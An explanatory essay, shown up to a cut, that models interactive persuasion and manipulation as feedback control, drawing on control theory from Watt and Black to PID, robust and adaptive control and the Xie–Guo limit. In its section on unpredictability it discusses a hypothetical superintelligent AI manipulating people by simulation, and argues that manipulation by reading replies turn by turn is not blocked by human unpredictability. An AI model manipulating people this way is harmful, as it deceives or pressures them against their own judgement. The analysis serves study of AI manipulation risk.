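# Feedback control with a poor model as an account of interactive manipulation

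## What is feedback control, and how could a conversation be an example of it?

Feedback control steers a system by measuring what it does and correcting the difference between the result and a chosen target. Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots all work this way. Engineers used feedback before they had a theory of it. In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor to keep its speed roughly constant. According to the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* lectures, James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of such devices eighty years later. Engineers still rely on feedback for machines they cannot predict well.

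The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the idea to people. In 1948 he named the wider study of control and communication "cybernetics", from the Greek word for steersman, and in 1950 he explained it to the general public in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He treated communication and control as one subject because anyone who directs another person has to attend to the messages that come back, which show whether the person has understood and obeyed the order.

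Wiener was thinking of orders given openly. Someone who wants to change another person's mind, or trick them into a choice, usually cannot order them to do it, but can still watch the reply and adjust. This suggests an account of interactive manipulation, where the manipulator sees each reaction before making the next move. On this account, the manipulator may be poor at predicting how the person will react, but makes up for it by adjusting to each actual reaction.

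### The parts of a control loop

In a room with a thermostat set to 20 °C, the room is the plant, the engineers' word for the system being controlled. The set point, the value that the controller should bring the plant to, is 20 °C. A thermometer is the sensor. If it reads 17 °C, the error, the gap between the set point and the measurement, is three degrees. The thermostat is the controller, which turns the sensor's reading into a command to the heater. The heater is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. Anything else that changes the temperature is a disturbance. Examples in the Illinois lectures include doors opening and closing, the weather outside and the number of people in the house.

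A heater on a timer has most of these parts but no sensor, so it runs for two hours each morning whether the room is freezing or already warm. According to a control textbook from Pearson, control is closed-loop, or feedback, if the controller measures the output and uses the measurement to compute its next action, and open-loop if it does not. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) sums up the open-loop approach as making a plan and executing it.

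Plans go wrong when the world differs from the planner's assumptions. *Feedback control systems*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, gives the example of a plate that should reach 150 °F. The designer assumes that the surroundings are at 70 °F and that each watt of heating warms the plate by one degree, so the plan calls for 80 watts. If the surroundings are really at 65 °F, the plate ends up five degrees too cold. If each watt yields only 0.9 of a degree, it ends up eight degrees too cold, and five watts of stray heat leave it five degrees too hot. The slides then add a temperature sensor and change the power in proportion to the error, so the plate gets more power when it is too cold and less when it is too hot. This moves the temperature toward 150 °F in all three cases, and nobody has to find out which assumption was wrong.

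Wiener defined feedback as control of a machine "on the basis of its actual performance rather than its expected ...". His example was a lift. If the door opens because the lift should have arrived by now, it may open onto an empty shaft, so the door should unlock only when the lift is actually there.

According to slides from Portland State University, feedback copes well with uncertainty and unpredictable disturbances, but it acts only after something undesirable has happened. It therefore suits tasks in which an error does little harm and another attempt is possible, as is the case in many conversations.

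### A conversation as a loop

Suppose a canvasser wants a resident to vote for a new tram line. The canvasser first argues that the line will shorten journeys. The resident answers that trams push up rents, so the canvasser switches from journey times to rent. The resident says that sounds fair, but the last scheme ran years late, so the canvasser turns to the building schedule. Each later message depends on the reply before it, which makes the conversation a feedback loop.

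| Part of the loop | Heated room | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room | The person |
| Set point | 20 °C | The belief or choice that the persuader is after |
| Output | The temperature | What the person really believes or intends |
| Sensor | The thermometer | The person's replies, as the persuader reads them |
| Error | Degrees above or below 20 | How far the person still seems to be from agreeing |
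| Controller | The thermostat | The persuader |
| Input | Heat | The next message |
| Disturbance | An open door, a cold night | A news story, a friend's opinion, a bad mood |

Others have made similar comparisons. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for testing how far users can control generative AI models, formalises a dialogue as a control process with the roles reversed: the user steers, the model is the plant, and each turn is one time step. Rivera (2013), in *Optimized Behavioral Interventions*, applied control terms to families receiving counselling visits, with the frequency of visits as the input.

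Two parts of the analogy fit only loosely, and the first is the sensor. A thermometer measures temperature directly, with a small error, but a persuader never observes a belief. The resident who says "that sounds fair" may agree, or may just want to end the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) models a listener's belief as a hidden state that changes from turn to turn. Its simulated listener breaks the persuader's message into separate claims, updates the hidden state, and then puts a response into words, which are all the persuader sees.

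Researchers can measure belief more precisely by asking people about it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before talking to an AI model and state their position again afterwards. But the second answer goes to the researchers, too late for the persuader to act on it. The outcome measure in such an experiment is therefore not the sensor in the feedback loop, and a study can record a large change of mind without showing that the persuader could detect it during the conversation.

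The input also fits the analogy loosely. Heat is measured in watts, so a controller can supply twice as much of it. A persuader instead chooses from an enormous set of possible sentences that lie on no single scale, so the instruction to correct in proportion to the error has no literal meaning in a conversation. A formal treatment can still include such inputs, and *GenCtrl* does so by taking the input to be any member of the set of possible inputs. However, results that engineers have proved for plants with numerical inputs do not automatically carry over. Applying them to conversation requires defining what "more" of a message would be.

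In one respect, a conversation is a better example of feedback than a heated room. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion to a textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, defines feedback as a connection between systems in which each influences the other. A room influences its thermostat only through its temperature, whereas a resident can ask what the canvasser is trying to do or try to change the canvasser's mind.

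### Forecasting and correcting

An individual forecast is a prediction of what one particular person will say, believe or do, for example that this resident will object about rent when told about journey times. A canvasser who had such forecasts for every possible message could plan the whole visit beforehand. That would be open-loop control, and it would be only as good as the forecasts.

Feedback draws on a different kind of information. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, separates what a controller has before it starts from what the system's behaviour supplies along the way. Guo defines a feedback law as a rule that computes the input at each step *t* from the outputs up to that step:

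*u*ₜ = *h*ₜ(*y*₀, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ)

In a conversation, the *y* terms are the replies so far, *u*ₜ is the next message, and *h*ₜ is whatever rule the persuader uses to choose that message based on those replies. The definition does not include the next reply, *y*ₜ₊₁, so it does not require the persuader to have any expectation of it. A persuader may form one while choosing what to say, and whether successful steering always involves such an expectation is a separate and harder question.

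The persuader needs some way to detect a miss and some idea of which way to correct. Wiener gives the example of a driver who notices the car swerving to the right and pulls it to the left. This works nearly as well in a heavy truck as in a small Austin, and the driver doesn't need a separate set of habits for each.

However, the driver has an advantage over the canvasser because turning the wheel left always takes the vehicle left. In engineering, the gain is how much the output changes per unit of input, and its sign gives the direction of the change. A thermostat wired in reverse has the wrong sign, so it would heat a hot room and increase the error. With people, the sign can differ from one listener to the next. A statistic that reassures one resident may strike another as a sales pitch and harden their opposition. Knowing the direction therefore requires knowing something about the person,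 though far less than predicting what they will say would require.

Can a persuader who cannot accurately predict how a particular person will respond still bring that person to a chosen belief or choice over several turns, if the person's replies show roughly how far off they are and the persuader has a fair idea of which messages will bring them closer?

Engineers have several controller designs for a plant they know poorly. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control computes its correction from the present error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. Robust control applies one fixed rule designed to work for every plant within a stated range of uncertainty. Adaptive control estimates how the plant behaves from its responses and retunes the control rule while running. A doorstep script that works tolerably on almost anyone resembles a robust controller. A canvasser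 who finds out that a resident cares about money, and changes approach for the rest of the visit, is closer to an adaptive one.

### Does unpredictability protect people?

The difference between forecasting and correcting matters because some writers take comfort in how hard people are to predict. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny initial differences soon grow into large ones. Parts of the brain behave chaotically, and errors in a forecast of such activity typically become large in less than a second. Even the most accurate physically possible copy of a brain would therefore soon stop matching the original, at least in whatever the chaos affects. A superintelligent AI might try to manipulate someone by simulating them, testing many messages on the simulation and sending the one that works best. This method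 fails if the simulation is impossible, so AI Impacts concludes that people are less "hackable" than they might otherwise seem.

The argument works against that method, which is an open-loop plan based on a forecast of an individual. It has much less force against a persuader who sends a message, reads the answer and tries again. AI Impacts itself notes that although nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, people can partly control it, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust their inputs daily as the uncertainty grows. It does not apply this point to persuasion, although it does expect that the most effective way to persuade someone would not be to emulate them. AI Impacts concludes only that manipulation "might" be harder, and it suggests looking at the most capable brainwashing that humans have managed on one another, a check it had not carried out.

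Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a related conclusion for a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that persuasion and forecasting events such as elections both have a high "irreducible error", the random part of the outcome that no amount of skill removes. They think trained humans are already close to the limit in both tasks, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than them at persuading people to act against their own interests.

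Grouping persuasion with forecasting is open to question. A forecaster commits to an answer and then waits, so any randomness in the event counts against the forecast. A persuader in conversation sees each reply and can respond to it, so even an unpredictable reply is no obstacle if it is easy to answer. But the comparison with feedback does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason. In many tests of persuasion, participants lose little or nothing by agreeing, and people may resist much harder when agreeing would hurt them. If so, the plant, here the person being persuaded, actively resists control, and the persuader may run out of useful messages before the person gives way.

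### Persuasion and manipulation

So far, "persuader" has covered both honest canvassers and swindlers. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. It includes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them, and manipulation, which is one harmful kind.

Philosophers have found it hard to say what makes an influence manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three rough families. Some hold that manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning, for example by working unnoticed, but people usually notice a guilt trip, which is still manipulative. Others see manipulation as trickery that leads a person into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted emotion.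 This fits Iago, who deceives Othello into jealousy, but is a poorer fit for plain nagging. A third group describes manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which accounts for nagging but not so well for Iago's deception. Some philosophers doubt that any definition could cover every case. A workable definition that draws on all three families is that manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement.

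Writers on manipulation already use the language of control. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. It also considers an algorithm that tries different notifications and page designs and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, such as buying a product. The algorithm may end up using methods that people would call manipulative if a human used them, although nobody intended this. Philosophers disagree about whether it manipulates anyone. In engineering terms it is clearly using feedback, but it may be learning what works on users in general rather than steering any one user through an exchange.

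Using feedback does not by itself make an influence manipulative. A teacher who sees a puzzled face and explains the point another way is running the same loop as a swindler who sees doubt and invents a reassuring lie. Both read the reply and correct; what separates them is the kind of message they are willing to send. (Engineers call the input they adjust the "manipulated variable", as Rivera does for the fuel flow to a furnace, and mean nothing sinister by it.)

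Experiments on conversation provide limited evidence about manipulation, because most record how far people's views moved, and a ten-point shift on a scale looks the same whether sound evidence or a lie produced it. Akbulut and colleagues set out to study manipulation specifically, but they call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because fair arguments as well as manipulative ones may have changed people's beliefs or behaviour. They count the manipulative cues in the AI model's messages separately. Research ethics also forbids inflicting real harm on participants, so even a study of harmful manipulation has to use mild stand-ins for it.

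## How can a controller work when its model is crude?

Long-distance telephone calls in the 1920s passed through many amplifiers in a row. Their vacuum tubes amplified more or less as the battery voltage changed, and these small changes added up along the line. Harold Black, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, first helped a colleague look for a better tube. According to ETHW's *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*, this failed, and in 1927 Black invented the negative feedback amplifier, which provides steady amplification despite variation in the tubes.

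Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, explained the method. The designer gives the amplifier far more gain than the job requires, then sends a fraction of the output back to the input, where it subtracts from the incoming signal. Call the tubes' own gain *A* and the returned fraction *b*. If the incoming signal is *x* and the output is *y*, the tubes receive *x* − *by* and multiply it by *A*, so *y* = *A*(*x* − *by*). Solving for the overall gain gives

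*y*/*x* = *A*/(1 + *Ab*)

With *b* = 0.01 and *A* = 10,000, the overall gain is 99.0. If the tubes become twice as strong, so that *A* = 20,000, the overall gain rises only to 99.5. As *A* grows, the gain approaches 1/*b*, or 100, so the designer needs to know only that *A* is large, not its exact value. In Black's tests, raising the supply from 240 to 260 volts changed the gain by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 decibels in an ordinary amplifier of similar size. A field trial in Morristown, New Jersey, ran seventy of the new amplifiers in series.

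Feedback does not reduce the effect of errors in the returned fraction *b*. If *b* is 0.011 instead of 0.01, the overall gain falls from 99 to 90. The designer can therefore use an imprecise amplifier, but the circuit that samples its output has to be accurate. Black could build that circuit from simple passive parts, which hold their values well. A persuader has to rely instead on reading replies, and one who habitually mistakes politeness for agreement will stop too early, however responsive the listener is.

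Black also had to know something about the timing of the feedback. If a signal comes back in step with the input, it reinforces the input instead of opposing it, and the amplifier starts to "sing", like a microphone held too close to its loudspeaker. To prevent this, he had to control the timing of signals at frequencies far above and below those the telephone line used.

### An example in turns

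Black's amplifier corrects itself continuously, whereas a persuader has to wait for each reply. A small example that moves in turns is closer to a conversation. Let the plant be

*y* = *gu* + *d*

where *u* is the input, *y* is the output, *g* is the gain and *d* is a constant disturbance. For a listener, *g* would be how strongly they respond to the persuader, and *d* would be the pull of everything else, such as the opinions of friends. (Messages do not really come in units, so the numbers only illustrate the logic.) The target is 10. The designer knows that *g* lies somewhere between 0.5 and 2, and knows nothing about *d*.

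An open-loop planner who assumes that *g* = 1 and *d* = 0 will choose *u* = 10. Suppose that *d* is really −2. If *g* is 0.5, the output is 3, and if *g* is 2, it is 18, both far from the target of 10.

A feedback controller can start from the same bad plan and then apply one rule after every turn:

next *u* = *u* + *k* × (target − *y*)

The designer picks the number *k*, which sets the size of the correction. Changing *u* by *k* times the error changes *y* by *gk* times the error, so

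new error = (1 − *gk*) × old error

The disturbance *d* has dropped out, because it shifts the old output and the new one equally. With *k* = 0.5, the outputs are:

| Gain of the plant | Opening plan | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.5 | 3.00 | 4.75 | 6.06 | 7.79 | 9.30 |
| *g* = 1 | 8.00 | 9.00 | 9.50 | 9.88 | 9.99 |
| *g* = 2 | 18.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

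The least responsive plant takes longest. Each correction leaves three quarters of its error, so about eight turns cut the error to a tenth, from 7 to 0.7. The rule contains no estimate of *g* or *d*, but it still moves the input toward the one value that produces an output of 10, which is 24 for the least responsive plant and 6 for the most responsive.

The error shrinks whenever *gk* lies between 0 and 2. Between 1 and 2, the output overshoots the target each time, but by less and less. Above 2, the overshoot grows. For example, with *g* = 2 and *k* = 1.5, *gk* is 3, and an error of −8 becomes 16, then −32.

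The designer therefore had to know the sign of *g* and an upper limit on its size. If *g* cannot exceed 2, any positive *k* below 1 will work. If *g* were negative, every correction would push the output further from the target, and a delay between input and output would narrow the safe range of *k*. Convergence does not require a lower limit on *g*, but that limit determines how long convergence can take. If *g* were only 0.05, the same rule would need 91 turns to cut the error to a tenth, and few residents would keep talking for that long.

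The plant does not have to be linear either. Suppose *y* = *f*(*u*) + *d*, where *f* is an unknown curve whose slope stays between 0.5 and 2. Each correction then multiplies the error by 1 minus *k* times the average slope over that step. With *k* = 0.5, this factor lies between 0 and 0.75, so for any such curve the error shrinks at least as fast as in the top row of the table.

### The three terms of PID control

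The rule in the example keeps a running total. At any turn, *u* equals the opening plan plus *k* times the sum of all the errors so far. Engineers call this integral action, and PID control adds two other corrections to it:

*u*(*t*) = *P* × *e*(*t*) + *I* × ∫*e*(*s*)d*s* + *D* × d*e*(*t*)/d*t*

Here *e* is the error, the integral adds up the error since the start, and the derivative is the error's current rate of change. The designer chooses the three gains *P*, *I* and *D*. *On the Capability of PID Control for Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (Zhao and Guo, 2016) states that more than 95% of the control loops in process industries are of this type, and that most of those leave out the derivative term.

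The proportional term responds to the present error. On its own, it usually stops short of the target. Suppose a room needs one kilowatt of heat to stay at 20 °C on a cold day, and the controller supplies half a kilowatt for each degree of error. At 20 °C the error is zero, so the heater is off and the room cools. The room settles almost two degrees too low, because the heater runs only while there is an error.

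The integral term removes this shortfall. While the room is too cold, the sum of past errors keeps growing, and the heat grows with it. The sum can stop changing only when the error is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at 20 °C. By then the integral term alone supplies the whole kilowatt, and the controller has needed no measurement of the draught or the thickness of the walls. Zhao and Guo prove that the integral term settles at exactly the value that cancels the unknown force acting on the plant at the set point.

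The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. If the room is warming quickly, the term reduces the heat before the temperature reaches 20 °C, which limits overshoot.

A persuader's version of integral action would be to keep adding arguments or pressure until the listener gives in, and then to maintain the level that worked. This makes sense if something else steadily pulls the listener the other way, but it is unnecessary if the listener would settle on the chosen view anyway. Zhao and Guo (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of PID Control for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, proved the engineering counterpart, that the proportional and derivative terms are enough if the plant would stay at the set point without any input.

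Integral action completely removes the error caused by a constant disturbance, but it lags behind a disturbance that keeps changing. If *d* in the turn-by-turn example fell by 0.5 every turn, the least responsive plant would settle 2 units short of the target. Zhao and Yuan (2023), in *Tracking performance of PID for nonlinear stochastic systems*, found the same pattern for a broad class of plants. The remaining error depends on how fast the disturbance and the target change, on the random noise and on the choice of gains.

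### What a fixed PID rule provably achieves

Engineers used PID controllers on complicated plants for decades with little theory to explain why they worked. Most of the theory covered linear plants, whose response to two inputs together is the sum of their responses to each. Most real plants are nonlinear. In their 2016 paper, Zhao and Guo considered an object that moves according to Newton's second law:

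acceleration = *f*(position, velocity) + *u*

The function *f* stands for all the other forces on the object. The designer does not know *f*, only a number *L* that limits how sharply it can vary. Changing the position and velocity by a combined distance of one unit changes the force by at most *L*. Zhao and Guo proved that for any *L*, however large, there are fixed values of *P*, *I* and *D* that bring the object to the set point for every such *f*, from any starting position and speed, with the error shrinking exponentially.

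They also gave a formula for suitable gains. For *L* = 2, it allows *P* = 13.31, *I* = 1.21 and *D* = 12.2. A controller with these gains will steer a pendulum, a spring or a damped, vibrating machine to any chosen position without having to identify which one it is steering, provided that the forces stay within the bound.

The same paper also gives the limits of this result. If the unknown force grows faster than in proportion to position and velocity, then for any choice of gains there are starting points from which the object never gets closer to the target. The theorem also fails for plants of third or higher order. In a second-order plant, the input changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. A third-order plant has one more step in between, and for any PID gains some plant of this kind will diverge, even if *L* is tiny. *Extended PID Control of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*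 (Zhao and Guo, 2019) handles higher-order plants by adding higher derivatives of the error. The designer must then know the sign of the input's gain and a lower bound on its size, and in general also how far from the target the plant might start. These limits apply to PID rules, but feedback of any kind also has a limit.

The theorems cannot guarantee that a persuader will succeed, because it is unclear how many steps lie between hearing an argument and changing one's mind, or whether a mind has anything like a fixed order. They do show that a controller can steer a plant whose behavior it cannot predict, since the same gains work on plants that would behave quite differently without control.

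Zhao and Guo's 2020 theorem allows the input to act in an unknown, nonlinear way, and covers plants with several inputs and outputs. The designer needs to know *L*₁ and *L*₂, which limit how sharply the forces vary with position and with velocity, and *g*₀, a lower bound on the input's effect. The turn-by-turn example also needed an upper bound on that effect, but the theorem does not, because a continuous controller can reverse an overshoot as soon as it begins. A controller that acts in turns must finish a whole step before it gets any result. Since conversation proceeds in turns, a persuader would still need the upper bound, because they would find out that they had pressed a sensitive listener too hard only after doing it.

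The 2020 theorem gave gains that were sure to work, but left open whether others would work too. Zhao (2026), in *Exact PID and PI Gain Regions for Uncertain Non-Affine MIMO Systems*, settled this in September 2026 for plants with two or more input channels by finding every set of gains that carries the guarantee. The condition is simplest for first-order plants under proportional and integral control:

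*I* + *LP* < *g*₀*P*²

Dividing by *P* gives *L* + *I*/*P* < *g*₀*P*. The right-hand side is the weakest proportional correction per unit of error. It has to exceed *L*, the fastest rate per unit of error at which the plant can make the error grow, by more than the integral term's share, *I*/*P*. With *L* = 5 and *g*₀ = 1, no positive *I* is safe at *P* = 5. At *P* = 8, any *I* below 24 is safe, whereas the limit under the earlier condition was 17.75.

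The improvement is larger for second-order plants. With *L*₁ = *L*₂ = 5, *g*₀ = 1 and *I* = 0.5, the 2020 condition requires both *P* and *D* to be above 21, but a simple tuning rule in Zhao's paper accepts *P* = 8 and *D* = 9. A designer can therefore use a controller that corrects much more gently than the older theory implied and still works for every plant within the bounds. For plants with a single input channel, Zhao found only a set of gains that certainly work and a larger set outside which none work.

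Zhao also points out that the controller needs an integral term here. The bounds limit only how sharply the unknown function varies, so the function could include any constant push, and a controller without an integral term would fail against some of those pushes.

These results all replace a model of the plant with a few bounds, but someone still has to supply the bounds. An engineer can often get them from physics or from tests on the machine. Bounds on a listener would have to come from experience with people in general, and an unusually touchy or stubborn person could fall outside them.

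### Robust control, and a controller with no margin for error

Robust control accounts for this kind of uncertainty from the start of the design. The engineer chooses a nominal plant, which is the best available guess, and a radius around it. All plants within that radius form a "ball" of possible plants. A plant can differ from the nominal one because the model has a wrong number, such as a gain that is 20% too high, or because it leaves out some behaviour. The engineer then looks for one fixed controller that works for the whole ball, usually the one with the best worst-case performance.

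In the turn-by-turn example, gains from 0.5 to 2 form a ball around 1.25 with a radius of 0.75. With *k* = 0.5, the worst plant in the ball keeps 75% of its error each turn. The best choice is *k* = 0.8, which leaves at most 60%, so five corrections always cut the error to less than a tenth. However, the plant with *g* = 2, which *k* = 0.5 would have corrected in one turn, now swings back and forth around the target. The guarantee holds only inside the ball. A plant with *g* = 3 would overshoot by 40% more each turn.

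In this simple case, the *k* that is best for the whole ball is also perfect for the plant at its centre, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If that were true in general, engineers could design the ideal controller for their best guess and trust it to tolerate small mistakes. In the 1970s they had some reason to hope so. The standard method found the controller that minimised a combined measure of error and effort. If that controller could measure the plant's full internal state, it was guaranteed to remain stable even when the plant's input had only a little over half the expected effect, or many times the expected effect.

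Usually, though, some of the state is hidden. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator therefore adds a Kalman filter, which uses a model of the plant to estimate the hidden state from noisy measurements. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that the design no longer guarantees any safety margin once this filter is added.

Doyle's proof is a single counterexample, a plant with two internal states, one input and one output. The design depends on two settings, how heavily the designer penalises errors and how much random disturbance the designer expects. If both are 60 in Doyle's units, the formulas in the paper imply that the loop becomes unstable once the input is more than 1% stronger than the model assumed. Higher settings can bring this margin as close to zero as one likes. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010), a controller may likewise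 work very well if the plant's gain is 1 and be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1.

Doyle showed that an LQG controller can be optimal and still fragile, though not that all of them are, so designers have to check the margins of each design. Robust control avoids this problem by including model errors in the design problem from the start. Doyle's result also complicates the idea that a crude model is good enough. The controller in the turn-by-turn example could use a crude model because it measured *y* directly. A persuader has to infer belief from replies, and so is closer to Doyle's controller, which also acts on an inference and can fail because of a tiny error in its model.

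### Adaptive control, and a controller that learned the wrong thing

An adaptive controller is designed to improve its model while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to autopilots of the 1950s. A fast aircraft handles so differently at different speeds and altitudes that an autopilot with constant gains might work in only a small part of the aircraft's range. Engineers wanted an autopilot that would adjust its own gains in flight.

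Most adaptive schemes rely on certainty equivalence, the principle of estimating the plant from the data so far and then acting as if the estimate were true. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) applies this principle to a learning controller, which fits the unknown parameters of a nonlinear system and then computes the best policy for the fitted values.

In the turn-by-turn example, this is much faster than a fixed rule. With *g* = 0.5, raising *u* from 10 to 13.5 raised *y* from 3 to 4.75. The controller can recover *g* by dividing the change in output by the change in input (1.75/3.5 = 0.5), and then work out that *d* = −2. It can now calculate that *u* = 24 will produce 10, and it hits the target on the third turn. The fixed rule with *k* = 0.5 was still 0.7 short after eight corrections.

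In some cases, an adaptive controller can even work without knowing the sign of the gain. *Learning-Enabled Robust Control with Noisy Measurements* (2022) considers a plant whose input may push in either direction with equal strength. The controller runs two models, one for each direction, and acts as if the one that has fitted the data better so far were true.

But the estimate depends on having informative data. If the second input in the example had been 10.1 instead of 13.5, the output would have risen by only 0.05, and a misreading of that size could have made *g* look like 0 or 1. Good control tends to produce uninformative data, because the controller stops varying the input once the output is close to its target. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this problem dual control. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the controller has to vary the input enough to learn about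 the plant, but not so much that the plant becomes unstable.

*Self-tuning regulators* re-estimate the plant at every step and act on the latest estimate. They can fail because they don't vary their inputs enough to learn how the plant responds. *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (2021) cites a proof that they do not always converge, and describes the usual remedy of adding some random variation to the inputs. A canvasser who talks only about journey times has the same problem, because the resident's replies won't show how they would have responded to a point about rent.

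By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive schemes were stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues objected that the proofs depended on unrealistic knowledge of the plant's structure. The designer could leave the plant's numbers unknown but needed an upper limit on its complexity and an exact figure for one feature of how its output follows its input. Real machines always have some fast behaviour that the model omits, such as a slight vibration, and some disturbance that nobody can remove, such as the hum of the electricity supply.

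Rohrs and colleagues showed how these two facts can combine to make the loop unstable. The schemes adjust each parameter at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by a measured signal. A steady hum appears in both, and the product of the two ripples does not average to zero, so the parameter drifts in one direction for as long as the hum lasts. The parameter is a feedback gain, and it eventually becomes high enough to set off the fast behaviour that the model left out.

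Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple plant with a heavily damped extra vibration, a constant target of 2 and a small sinusoidal disturbance. For several hundred seconds, the output showed only a mild ripple and seemed to have settled. Meanwhile, one of the controller's parameters was drifting, and eventually the system became unstable. A constant target gives the controller enough information to determine only one parameter, but this controller was adjusting two, so they could drift together for a long time without visibly affecting the output. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence in practice.

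A persuader who adapts could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the resident keeps frowning because of a headache. A canvasser who takes each frown as a reaction to the last argument will keep revising a model of the resident that was adequate to begin with, and may not be able to tell from the resident's polite replies that the model is getting worse.

Control engineers responded by repairing adaptive control, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov, either making sure that the target signal varied enough to keep the parameter estimates accurate or changing the adjustment rule so that the estimates could not drift indefinitely. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, took the second approach, confining the estimates to a region fixed in advance. They proved that, whatever the target signal, all signals then stay within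 bounds for a class of plants that includes the one Rohrs and colleagues had used. Acting on an estimate can sometimes be safe even without such limits. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) proves that, for a one-dimensional plant, plain certainty equivalence tolerates any unmodelled behaviour that feeds back less than half of the signal it receives.

Engineers used to add adaptation to basic controllers that had little robustness. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends combining the two approaches by making the basic controller robust before letting it adapt. A canvasser following this advice would start from the all-purpose doorstep script and tailor it only within limits, so that a misread reply does little damage.

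## How much ignorance can feedback overcome?

The theorems on PID control cover one family of feedback rules. Where those rules fail, a more sophisticated rule might succeed, perhaps one that uses every past response to adjust its method. Guo therefore considers all possible feedback rules and asks how little a designer can know about a plant before none of them works. For a few simple kinds of plant, this limit is an exact number.

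The basic plant moves in turns:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*y*ₜ) + *u*ₜ + *w*ₜ₊₁

The plant's next output is the sum of the input, some noise, and a function *f* of the present output. The designer knows neither *f* nor the limit on the noise, only that a limit exists. The control rule only has to keep the output and the input from growing without bound, wherever the plant starts.

No rule could cope with every conceivable *f*, so Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, limited how sharply *f* can change. For any two outputs *x* and *y*,

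|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L*|*x* − *y*| + *c*

*L* limits how quickly the plant's responses diverge as its outputs move apart. The constant *c* can be any finite number and allows for sudden jumps. Xie and Guo proved that if *L* is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.914, one feedback rule keeps the plant bounded for every such *f*. If *L* is at or above this threshold, every rule fails on at least one plant in the class. Control theorists call the threshold the Xie–Guo constant.

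When *L* is below 1, the plant stays bounded under any constant input, without feedback. Feedback raises the limit on *L* from 1 to 2.914.

### Reusing the nearest precedent

The controller achieves this with a simple rule: after each turn, it subtracts its input from the output that followed, which leaves the plant's own response plus noise. It stores the result with the earlier output that produced it. On each new turn, it finds the past output most similar to the present one, assumes the plant will respond as it did then, and corrects for that response.

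Suppose the outputs have ranged from 0 to 10 and the present output is 6. The closest past output was 5.5. On that turn the input was −3 and the next output was 9, so the plant itself contributed 12. The controller assumes the plant will contribute 12 again and chooses an input of −7, which would bring the next output to 5, the midpoint of the range. If *L* is 2 and there are no jumps or noise, this assumption is off by at most 1, so the next output lands between 4 and 6.

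Xie and Guo explain that the rule aims at the midpoint instead of the target to keep the next output near past outputs, because the guess is only as good as the precedent it is based on. Once the present output is close enough to a past one, the rule switches to the target.

The designer does not have to supply *L*, *c* or the size of the noise. The original rule needed a growing number of records of past responses, but Yao (2026) proved in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records* that six are enough for every *L* below the constant. Yao's version discards a record when the records on either side of it are close together compared with the range covered so far. In a simulation of a power converter held at 160 volts, Yao's version never kept more than six records, whereas an earlier scheme kept up to 190. The largest voltage error with Yao's version was similar to those of two standard proportional-integral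 controllers.

An example from Yao's paper also shows where the constant comes from. Let *f*(*x*) = *Lx* + 1, with no noise and a start at 0. At first every output is a new high, so the nearest precedent is always the previous output and the midpoint is half the present one. The rule then gives

*y*ₜ₊₁ = (*L* + ½)*y*ₜ − *Ly*ₜ₋₁

| Output on turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
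| *L* = 2 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.25 | 5.63 | 5.56 | 2.69 |
| *L* = 3 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 9.25 | 21.88 | 48.81 | 105.22 |

With *L* = 2, the run of new highs ends on the fifth turn. The output then falls back among earlier values, and the controller's estimates become accurate. With *L* = 3, each output is so far from the nearest earlier value that the correction is never large enough to stop the growth. The formula can produce endless growth only if the equation *z*² − (*L* + ½)*z* + *L* = 0 has real solutions, which for *L* above 1 requires *L* to be at least 3/2 + √2.

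A designer who knew that *f*(*x*) was 3*x* + 1 could control this plant in one turn, but the theorem concerns a designer who does not know *f* and needs a single rule that works on every plant with the same *L*.

### Knowing everything except one number

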